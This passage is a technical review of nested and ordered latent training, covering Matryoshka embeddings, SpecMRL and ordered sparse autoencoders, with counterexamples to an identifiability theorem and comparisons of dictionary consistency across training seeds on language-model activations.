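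The comparison with spaced-prefix training is more useful. Suppose that the data have eight uncorrelated components with variances 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1, and that the losses apply to prefixes of 2, 4 and 8 latents. They fix which components belong to latents 1–2, which to latents 3–4 and which to latents 5–8. Within each of these blocks, the latents can swap places or mix freely. The table shows what happens if the components are in reverse order within each block:

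| Latents kept | Error, components in order | Error, reversed within blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 29 |
| **2** | **21** | **21** |
| 3 | 15 | 16 |
| **4** | **10** | **10** |
| 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 |
| **8** | **0** | **0** |

Training uses only the rows in bold, and they are identical. Mixing latents across a boundary does change the loss. For example, rotating latents 2 and 3 by 45° raises the error with two latents from 21 to 21.5.

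Talukder and colleagues found this pattern in linear autoencoders trained on artificial data and on Fashion-MNIST. Spaced-prefix training matched the principal subspaces at the trained sizes but diverged from them at sizes in between. Full-prefix training closely matched the individual principal directions, except near the end, where neighbouring variances are almost equal. The comparison is flawed because the full-prefix models also had a correction after every training step that made the decoder columns orthonormal, so the loss may not fully explain their better alignment.

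### Shared and separate heads

A head is the set of output weights, such as a classifier or a linear decoder, that turns a prefix into a prediction. Talukder and colleagues use one head for all prefix sizes, as in MRL-E, whereas standard MRL trains a separate head for each.

With separate heads, even a loss at every length fixes only the space that each prefix spans, so each latent can still contain any mixture of the ones before it. If the correct latents are z₁ and z₂, the second can become z₁ + z₂, because the two-latent head can subtract z₁ again. In terms of Varıcı and colleagues' second requirement, the new latent completes a best solution of size 2 without being orthogonal to the first.

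A shared head rules this out, because the same weights also have to work for the shorter prefix. For a linear autoencoder with eight latents, the number of free entries in the mixing matrix is:

| Losses at | Separate heads | Shared head |
|---|---|---|
| 8 only | 64 | 64 |
| 2, 4 and 8 | 44 | 24 |
| Every length | 36 | 8 |

Only the combination of a shared head and a loss at every length leaves nothing free but the scales of the latents.

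With separate heads and a loss at every length, one can repair the latents after training by predicting each from the earlier ones with linear regression and keeping only the remainder. In the example, this removes the z₁ part of the second latent and leaves z₂. The repair works because principal components are uncorrelated. It doesn't help with spaced sizes, where the order within a block is unknown.

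Contrastive embedding models have no head. They compare two prefixes by their inner product, and each latent adds one term to it, so they behave like models with a shared head. They also start with less freedom, because rotating the latents preserves inner products but mixing them in general does not. With losses at prefix lengths 2, 4 and 8, the latents within each block can still be rotated, and with a loss at every length only their signs can change.

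Saving computation is a weaker reason for skipping lengths when the head is shared, because the class scores are running sums and a single pass through the classifier produces the scores for every prefix. With 2,048 latents and 1,000 classes, turning all the scores into probabilities takes about 2 million exponentials, which is very little computation compared with running a ResNet50. Talukder and colleagues estimate that for a deep classifier, the extra computation grows in proportion to the number of latents, but they count a separate pass through the classifier for every prefix.

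### An order that follows the objective

PCA puts high-variance directions first because its loss is squared reconstruction error. The same nesting with a different loss should produce a different order. Penalties such as those of Bao and colleagues also order a linear autoencoder's latents, but always by variance, because the penalties don't depend on the task.

Talukder and colleagues tested this with Fisher's criterion, which scores how well a direction separates labelled classes by dividing the variance between class averages by the variance within classes. Linear discriminant analysis finds the directions with the highest scores, which are called discriminant directions.

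The artificial data had 20 classes and two groups of coordinates. Fifty coordinates contained only noise, and the other 19 contained the class differences:

| | Largest variance | Highest Fisher score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise coordinates | 25 | 0 |
| Class coordinates | 0.06 | 5 |

PCA puts the noise first, whereas Fisher's criterion starts with the class differences. Full-prefix training almost exactly recovered the leading principal directions under the reconstruction loss and the discriminant directions under the Fisher loss.

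The theory behind the second result has a gap. The Fisher loss doesn't use the decoder, and for each prefix it depends only on the space that the latents span, so it acts like a loss with separate heads. If the first latent follows the first discriminant direction, the loss is the same whether the second follows the second direction or the sum of the first two. Something else must have selected the individual directions in the experiment, perhaps the small stabilising term in the loss or the weight penalty.

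On Fashion-MNIST, no method recovered the discriminant directions well. Both nested methods stopped at a higher Fisher loss than the methods without nesting, so optimisation was at least part of the problem.

Talukder and colleagues also trained a nonlinear classifier with 16 latents on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They compared full-prefix training with a size penalty that is heavier for later latents. They measured each latent's average size and how well a classifier could recognise the digits from that latent alone. The rank correlation between these two measures, which is 1 when both put the latents in the same order, was 0.956 with full-prefix training and 0.850 with the penalty. Full-prefix training also came close to its final accuracy with about three latents, while the penalty needed about six.

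These results fit the idea that the order follows the task, but the comparison is narrow. The penalty acts directly on the size of the latents, so size is unsurprisingly a poorer guide to usefulness there. Talukder and colleagues introduced the penalty as an exploratory baseline and didn't include spaced-prefix training in this test.

The PCA argument doesn't apply to a deep classifier. A flexible enough encoder could store the digit in the first latent, as a number from 0 to 9, and a linear classifier with suitable offsets could read all ten digits from it. The loss would then not determine the other 15 latents. The order found in practice must therefore depend partly on what the network can easily learn.

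### Building the order into the embedding

The method in *SpecMRL*, from October 2026, doesn't rely on the loss alone to produce an order. It works as follows:

1. Training learns an extra matrix W along with the embedding model.
2. The eigenvectors of WWᵀ, sorted by eigenvalue, give a set of perpendicular directions.
3. The embedding's coordinates along these directions become the new latents.
4. The usual MRL losses apply to prefixes of the new latents.

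Computing exact eigenvectors at every step would be slow and unstable, so the method updates the previous directions with one matrix multiplication and makes them perpendicular again. After training, the directions stay fixed. Encoding 100,000 passages took 0.4% longer than with MRL.

The SpecMRL team trained three language models this way and tested them on MTEB. At half length, each scored higher than the full-length MRL version of the same model. To find out where the gains came from, they also trained several variants of the smallest Qwen3 model:

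| Latents | MRL | With a linear layer | Perpendicular directions, no order | Directions from variance | SpecMRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 60.6 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| 512 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 61.6 |
| 256 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 61.3 |
| 128 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 59.3 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| 64 | 54.7 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 58.5 |

The fourth column shows a version that keeps the learned perpendicular directions but doesn't sort them by eigenvalue, which separates the effect of orthogonality from that of order. With 64 latents, this version accounts for 2.5 of the 3.8 points that SpecMRL gains over MRL, and sorting adds the other 1.3. The linear layer in the third column gains 2.3 points without an orthogonality constraint, so most of the benefit attributed to orthogonality seems to come from adding a trainable layer. Sorting contributes more than orthogonality itself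 at every reduced length.

The fifth column shows results for a method that takes the directions from the variance of the embeddings in each training batch, which is close to running PCA during training. It does worse than SpecMRL at every length, so for text search and classification, ordering directions by variance worked less well than learning the order through the task.

The SpecMRL loss doesn't determine a complete order either. The similarity between two prefixes depends only on the space that their directions span, so rotating the directions between two consecutive trained sizes among themselves changes none of the losses. Any order among those directions has to come from how the method computes and updates them.

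Some evidence suggests that useful order does arise this way. Without the losses at 128 and 64 latents, MRL's score with 64 latents fell from 54.7 to 49.9, while SpecMRL's fell only from 58.5 to 57.2. Both models then had to rely on whatever order existed within their first 256 latents, and SpecMRL's was much better. Part of MRL's weakness at 64 latents in the main comparison arose because the loss at that size had a tenth of the weight given to the full embedding. With equal weights, its gap to SpecMRL narrowed from 3.8 points to 2.8.

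The learned order also differs from the order PCA gives for the finished embeddings. The span of SpecMRL's first 128 latents overlaps by 43% with the span of the first 128 principal directions, compared with 28% for MRL and 12% for a random choice. The last 5% of SpecMRL's latents hold 22% of the embedding's squared length, although they should matter least. Removing them raised the average score from 60.9 to 61.4, and the team has not found out why they hold so much of the squared length.

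## Testing the PCA guarantee on sparse dictionaries, 2025 to 2026

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, December 2025) states a theorem that would extend the guarantee of nested dropout to sparse autoencoders. According to the theorem, if the loss applies at every prefix length, training recovers the true dictionary, with its atoms in order of frequency. The theorem is wrong as stated, as an example with two latents shows. The extension looks plausible because a sparse autoencoder's decoder is linear, all prefixes share it, and each latent adds its own term to the reconstruction.

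### What sparsity fixes by itself

The theorem builds on an older result about unique sparse codes. Suppose that every input is a combination of at most s atoms from an unknown dictionary. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition at sparsity s if two different codes, each with at most s active latents, never give the same output. The difference between two such codes can involve 2s latents, so the condition requires any 2s atoms to be linearly independent. (The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, and it has to exceed 2s.)

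For example, the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 satisfy the condition for one active latent because no two are parallel. They fail it for two, because the point (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two atoms and √2 times the third. Language models have many more dimensions. With 768 dimensions and 40 active latents, any 80 atoms must be linearly independent, and randomly chosen atoms almost surely are.

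*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proved that under this condition, enough data determine the dictionary up to permutation and scale. The proof is short when only one latent is active. Every input then lies on the line through one atom, so any other dictionary that reproduces all the inputs with one active latent must have an atom on each of those lines. These lines are all different, so a second dictionary of the same size has the same atoms, perhaps in a different order and with different lengths.

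In one version of the theorem, "enough data" means s + 1 random inputs for every possible set of s atoms. For 100 atoms with 5 active, that is about 450 million inputs. For 4,096 atoms with 80 active, there are more than 10¹⁶⁹ possible sets, and no real dataset comes near the number of inputs this would take. These amounts are sufficient but may be far more than necessary.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied the result to SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest latents (TopK SAEs). They argued that training pushes such an SAE towards the theorem's conditions of exact sparsity, zero reconstruction error and an encoder that recovers any sparse code from its output. To test this, they matched the atoms of two dictionaries one to one and averaged the cosines between matched pairs. On artificial data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the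 true atoms, while SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty scored 0.63. On language-model activations, two TopK SAEs trained from different random starting points (seeds) scored about 0.80 against each other.

A cosine of 0.80 between two atoms is an angle of 37°, so the real dictionaries are similar but clearly not the same. One likely reason is that the theorem assumes zero error, whereas the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries of Bussmann and colleagues left nearly 30% of the variance unexplained.

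Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions that allow for some error. They replace the spark condition with one that measures how distinct the atoms are. For a dictionary D and sparse codes z, it requires

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Dz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

For two atoms of length one, δ is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 at 90°, 0.87 at 30° and almost 1 at 1°, although the spark condition holds at all three angles. Nelson and colleagues check the inequality only for combinations of latents that the data produce. If the inequality holds, the error is low, and the latents occur in varied enough combinations, then two trained SAEs must be nearly the same up to order and sign.

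They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, because one dictionary can describe the same input in several ways once some error is allowed. In TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.81, but the sets of active latents shared only 40% of their union, or about 23 of the 40 latents active on each input.

### The ordered sparse autoencoder

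In the ideal case, sparsity determines the atoms except for their order and scale. Fixing the atoms' length sets the scale, so nesting would only have to determine the order.

The ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues keeps the s largest of its K latents, then applies the reconstruction loss to prefixes of the result:

$$L=\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}p_\ell\;\mathbb{E}\Big\|x-\sum_{i\le\ell}f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2$$

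Every prefix length ℓ has a positive weight p_ℓ, so no block of latents is free to change places, as it is when a Matryoshka SAE uses a few fixed sizes. The theorem assumes that the data come exactly from a dictionary that satisfies the spark condition, with non-negative codes and atoms of length one. The argument has three steps:

1. Any dictionary that minimises the nested loss also minimises the ordinary loss, so it reconstructs the data perfectly.
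2. By the uniqueness result, a perfect sparse reconstruction must use the true atoms, in some order.
3. The true atoms are numbered by how often they occur, so the learned order must be the same.

The second step is sound if there is enough data. The first corresponds to the 2014 theorem that nesting does not worsen reconstruction. That theorem depends on nested optima, but Wang and colleagues try to prove the first step without them. They suppose that an optimum leaves some error, then turn the last atom slightly towards that error. This should lower the loss, contradicting the assumption that the solution was optimal.

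Rotating the last atom lowers the loss only if the remaining error correlates with the last latent's activity. At an optimum there is no such correlation, because the last atom is already fitted as well as possible to the inputs that use it. The proof has a separate case for a last latent that is never active. This case includes the claim that removing the latent would lower the loss, but removing an unused latent does not change the loss.

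### Two vectors 30° apart

The following counterexample is not in the paper. Each input is one of two unit vectors 30° apart. The first occurs 60% of the time and the second 40%. The SAE has two latents, only one of which may be active at a time, and the two prefix lengths each have weight one half. The vectors aren't parallel, so the spark condition holds.

| Dictionary | Error with latent 1 only | Error with both latents | Nested loss |
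|---|---|---|---|
| The two true atoms | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Latent 1 along the first vector, latent 2 unused | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Latent 1 in the best compromise direction, latent 2 unused | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

With the true dictionary, the second vector activates latent 2, so the shorter prefix has no active latent and its error is 1. If latent 1 codes both vectors, the second has an error of sin² 30° = 0.25 at both lengths. Turning latent 1 by about 12° towards the second vector lowers the average error further. Any solution that uses latent 2 has a loss of at least 0.20, so no other arrangement does better. The optimum therefore merges two true features into one latent and leaves the other latent unused, although the dictionary has room for both features.

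PCA avoids this because all its latents are active on every input, so a later one can correct the error an earlier one leaves. Here the sparsity limit allows only one of them to be active.

Whether this failure occurs depends on the angle between the vectors and the weights on the prefixes. At these frequencies, the true dictionary has a lower loss when the vectors are more than about 55° apart. At 30°, it has a lower loss if the weight on the shorter prefix is below about 0.16. Random directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so this kind of merging is mainly a risk for related concepts, whose directions overlap.

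### Frequency, energy and abstraction

The third step of the argument fails even when training finds the right atoms. The proof shows only that the true atoms are numbered by frequency, not that the loss prefers frequent atoms.

If the true atoms are perpendicular and the code is correct, latent i reduces the average error by its energy, defined here as its frequency times its mean squared activation when active. As in nested dropout, the loss gives the most weight to the earliest latents, so it is lowest when they have the most energy.

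For example, suppose atom A is active on 10% of inputs at size 3, and atom B on 50% at size 1. A's energy is 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 and B's is 0.5 × 1² = 0.5. With equal weights on the two prefix lengths, the loss is 0.25 if A comes first and 0.45 if B does. If the two atoms never occur together and only one latent may be active, putting A first is optimal over all dictionaries, which contradicts the theorem.

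Peter and Søgaard ranked the latents of an ordinary SAE by mean squared activation, which is the same quantity. If the atoms are perpendicular, this ranking gives the same order as nested training but doesn't require that training.

Neither frequency nor energy measures how abstract a concept is. A parent concept is at least as frequent as any of its children, so sorting by frequency would put parents before their children, but it would also put a common punctuation mark before a rare abstract idea. A reader of Nabeshima's post pointed out that sorting by energy can even put a child before its parent, if the child is strongly active.

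### Feature hedging

Even perpendicular atoms can mix if they tend to occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe what happens when an SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated features. Ideally, the latent would follow one feature and ignore the other. Instead it takes on a component of the missing feature, because this lowers the average error. They compare this distortion, feature hedging, with absorption:

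| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Squared reconstruction error |
| Relation needed | Parent and child | Any correlation |
| Features with their own latent | Both | One of the two |
| Worse in | Wide dictionaries | Narrow dictionaries |

In one of their examples, a parent feature occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with its child in 10%. The features are perpendicular and have length one. A single latent along the parent has an average error of 0.10, which falls to 0.07 if the latent leans 17° towards the child. This direction is the first principal component of the data, computed without subtracting the mean. A very short prefix therefore does something like PCA, which is wrong here because it blends the two features.

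Giving the child its own latent doesn't remove the problem if the shorter prefix still has a loss. On the same data, with two latents that can both be active and equal weights on the two prefixes, the true dictionary has a nested loss of 0.050. Tilting the first atom 9° towards the child lowers this to 0.042 but introduces a small error into the full reconstruction. The error occurs because codes can't be negative, so the second latent can't subtract the unwanted part when the parent occurs alone. This is a second counterexample to the claim that nesting doesn't worsen the full reconstruction, with true atoms at right angles.

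Chanin and colleagues found that when two features are negatively correlated and only one has its own latent, that latent takes on a negative component of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent hedging between features that are merely positively correlated, but not between a parent and its child. The child never occurs without the parent, so mixing some of the child into the parent's latent doesn't make that latent active more often.

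*HiPACE* (2026), an analysis of absorption, has the same difficulty. It notes that when the first prefix of a Matryoshka SAE has only one latent, that latent matches the parent only under a further assumption about the data or training.

### Adding latents to a real dictionary

Chanin and colleagues also tested on language models whether adding latents leaves the earlier ones unchanged, as it does in PCA. They trained an SAE, then continued training two copies, one with 64 added latents and one without. They measured how far the original atoms had moved along the directions of the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. If the original latents had contained no parts of other features, training with the new latents would have removed nothing from them.

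In tests on Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents all showed some hedging, and it was far worse in those with 4,096 latents or fewer. In one case, a single added latent came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

The short prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE act as very narrow dictionaries, so Chanin and colleagues conclude that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. They propose giving short prefixes less weight so that the two distortions roughly cancel. They trained SAEs with five prefix sizes, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and set each prefix's weight to a fixed multiple of the next longer prefix's weight. A multiple of about 0.75 gave better results than equal weights or no nesting on three kinds of test, including how well a few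 latents could identify a concept. With that multiple, the shortest prefix has about a third of the weight of the full dictionary. Scores on one other test improved when short prefixes had heavier weights, which they could not fully explain.

In sparse dictionaries, the weights determine how much of one feature leaks into another, although they don't matter in PCA. Chanin and colleagues show that a single weight can't always balance every pair of parent and child features at once.

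### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers have also built large artificial datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations between features and hierarchies of parent and child features. On average, 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs trained on language models probably also have far fewer latents than there are features.

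Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best of the five types tested, despite poor reconstruction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used each latent to detect its closest feature, the best average F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was about 0.88 out of 1. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers scored 0.97, so the information was available in the data. They name hedging, in which an SAE that is too narrow mixes features to lower its error, as one remaining cause of imperfect recovery.

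*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports much worse results for Matryoshka SAEs on different data, with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. Although the dictionaries had the right number of latents, Matryoshka SAEs and two other types recovered almost none of the features. They still explained 67% to 73% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of the features in at least one setting.

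With twenty active latents, the spark condition requires any 40 atoms to be linearly independent, which random atoms in 100 dimensions almost surely are. So the condition held, and at least one kind of SAE could find the answer. But the condition guarantees a unique answer only when reconstruction is perfect, and an SAE that explains only 70% of the variance can use quite different atoms. This test also has 32 features per dimension, compared with about 21 in *SynthSAEBench*, which spreads its directions apart and includes the families that nesting is meant to help with.

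### Ordered SAEs on artificial data

Ordered SAEs may still work well despite the flaws in the theorem. Wang and colleagues first tested them on artificial data with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions. Each input had 5 active atoms, chosen with unequal probabilities, so the true order was known.

They measured two things. The match score is the average cosine between paired atoms, after finding the best one-to-one pairing. Order agreement is the rank correlation between the positions of paired atoms, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for a random one. The results, averaged over ten seeds, were:

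| SAE | Match between seeds | Match with true atoms | Order agreement with truth | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.119 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.734 | 0.007 |

The ordered SAE does best on every measure, but its margin is suspiciously large. The true dictionary would give zero error under the ordinary loss, so an ordinary SAE with an error of 0.026 had not reached its optimum. Wang and colleagues were surprised that the more constrained model had the lowest error. The experiment also used unit sweeping, which freezes early latents once they have converged, so the ordered SAE's loss may not explain all of the improvement.

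The low order agreement of the Matryoshka SAEs can't be due only to the free ordering of latents within each group. With five groups of equal size, each containing the right atoms in random order, the agreement would still be about 0.96. The score of 0.119 means that most atoms were either in the wrong groups or not learned at all.

The match score allows for any permutation, so an SAE with the same atoms in a different order would score just as well. A better score therefore doesn't show that ordering removed the ambiguity it was designed to remove. The ordered SAE found better atoms, which is a separate benefit.

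The table also shows that agreement between seeds can be a poor measure of correctness. Ordinary SAEs matched each other more closely than they matched the truth (0.572 against 0.479), so they must have shared some of their mistakes. Ordered SAEs scored higher against the truth (0.814) than against each other. Their score between seeds was close to 0.814², or 0.66, roughly as expected if each seed's errors were independent.

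A second experiment followed the design of Song and colleagues, with 32 atoms in 16 dimensions and 3 active. This time, the ordered, Matryoshka and TopK SAEs all matched the true atoms at about 0.9 when the atoms were almost equally common. The ordered SAE had an order agreement of about 0.5, better than TopK's, but its reconstruction error was higher. This seems to be a more realistic picture of the benefit of ordering, since the baselines had learned the dictionary properly.

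Neither experiment can show whether the order follows frequency or energy. In the first, every atom's activations have the same size distribution, so the most frequent atoms also have the most energy. Giving rare atoms larger activations would separate frequency from energy.

### Ordered SAEs on language models

Wang and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 80 active at a time, and compared nine seeds of each type in pairs. The ordered SAEs reconstructed slightly worse, so they compared checkpoints with similar errors.

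Order agreement between seeds reached almost 0.8 for the ordered SAE. For the Matryoshka SAE with fixed prefixes, it was close to zero within the first block of 128 latents and then rose to about 0.5. This pattern is expected when the loss orders the blocks but not the latents inside them.

The match scores were more mixed. The ordered SAE's early atoms agreed well between seeds, but agreement then fell sharply. It dropped below that of the Matryoshka SAE with random prefixes somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents, and over the whole dictionary it was lower than that of either Matryoshka version.

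Two dictionaries can have a high order agreement even when many of their latents are out of order. If they agreed perfectly on the first half of their latents and the second half were matched at random among themselves, the score would still be about 0.875. A score of 0.8 could therefore occur when the early latents are well ordered but the later ones have no useful order.

On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the team trained five seeds on each of two text collections, the Pile and Dolma. The ordered SAE again had the best order agreement after the first 128 latents. Its atoms matched better than the random-prefix version's only up to about latent 128, and the fixed-prefix version's atoms matched better than the ordered SAE's. Scores were 0.1 to 0.2 lower when the SAEs being compared were trained on different collections.

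A further test suggests why the late latents do badly. When two ordered SAEs started from the same random weights but trained on different text, their order agreement was close to 1 and their match score over the full dictionary was 0.8. The shared starting weights may explain this agreement, because the order of the latents hardly changed during training, whereas it changed a lot in the random-prefix Matryoshka SAE. Wang and colleagues suspect that ordered SAEs update their late latents much less than their early ones. If so, the late latents stay close to their starting weights, so they match when two SAEs share those weights and differ when they don't.

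Nested dropout had this problem in 2014, because truncation usually removed the late latents. A loss at every prefix length is meant to determine the order of all the latents, but it trains the late ones least, and they make up most of a large dictionary. Unit sweeping might have helped, but the language-model experiments did not use it.

Wang and colleagues also inserted latents from dictionaries of 65,536 one at a time into dictionaries of 4,096. If a latent improved the reconstruction, they counted it as missing from the smaller dictionary. They counted 74% of latents as missing for ordinary SAEs, 53% for random-prefix Matryoshka SAEs and 34% for ordered ones, and conclude that the small ordered dictionary is more complete. However, a late latent that has barely moved from its random starting direction would also fail to improve the reconstruction, so part of the difference may come from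 poor latents in the large dictionary.

### Differences that reordering cannot repair

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training runs differ more in which atoms they learn than in the order of those atoms. The team trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with a different seed and 16,384 latents, on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. Many latents reappeared in almost every SAE, and a smaller group in almost none.

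The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic explanations of the unstable latents more often described surface features of the text, such as word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

Yet the unstable atoms together covered much the same part of the activation space for every seed, so they were not just noise. That part was smaller than the one the stable atoms covered. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often choose different sets of directions within the same region. In an artificial dataset whose true features lay in a small subspace, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace but not the features.

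This resembles the mixed components of a linear autoencoder. Sparsity should prevent such mixing, and for the stable latents it apparently does. For the others, ordering the latents would help only if the nested loss differed between the possible mixtures. Because the unstable latents are rare, they probably have little energy to distinguish them and would probably come late in an ordered SAE, where training is weakest.

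Combining several training runs is another way to get a consistent dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After a little more training, the resulting SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones and had far fewer unstable latents.

### Distilling a reusable core

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, also look for latents that survive retraining, but they judge latents by their effect on the language model. (The conference ICML lists the work under a later title, *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders*.) Each cycle works like this:

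1. Train a Matryoshka SAE in which a small group of latents, the core, belongs to every prefix.
2. Score the core and the latents of the shortest prefix. The score multiplies a latent's activation by how sensitive the language model's prediction error is to changes along its atom.
3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set becomes the next core.
4. Start a new SAE. Copy the core's encoder weights into it and freeze them, and give everything else new random values.

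Martin-Linares and Ling started with a published Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and ran seven cycles. Their final core was the 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles.

They then used this core to train new SAEs at several sparsity levels. These had less absorption than standard Matryoshka SAEs and did better on several other tests, but automatic explanations of their latents became much less accurate when few latents were active. The main version exempts the core from the sparsity limit, so these SAEs have some extra active latents. A version with the usual limit on all latents showed similar trends.

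As a control, the pair trained an SAE with a core of 197 random directions. During training, the SAE almost stopped using that core, whereas an SAE given the distilled core kept using it. The distilled directions are therefore useful to a newly trained SAE, and aren't used merely because they were supplied.

The result is still weaker than recovering the same latents independently. The encoder directions agree between SAEs because each new SAE receives a frozen copy of them. The decoder atoms and activation thresholds start fresh each time, so a core latent can become active more or less often and contribute something different to the reconstruction. In short trials at different sparsity levels, many core latents survived from cycle to cycle only when up to 160 or 320 of the other latents could be active at a time, far above the 40 used in the main comparisons of Bussmann and colleagues.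 A stronger test would repeat the whole process from a different starting dictionary and count how many of the 197 latents reappear.
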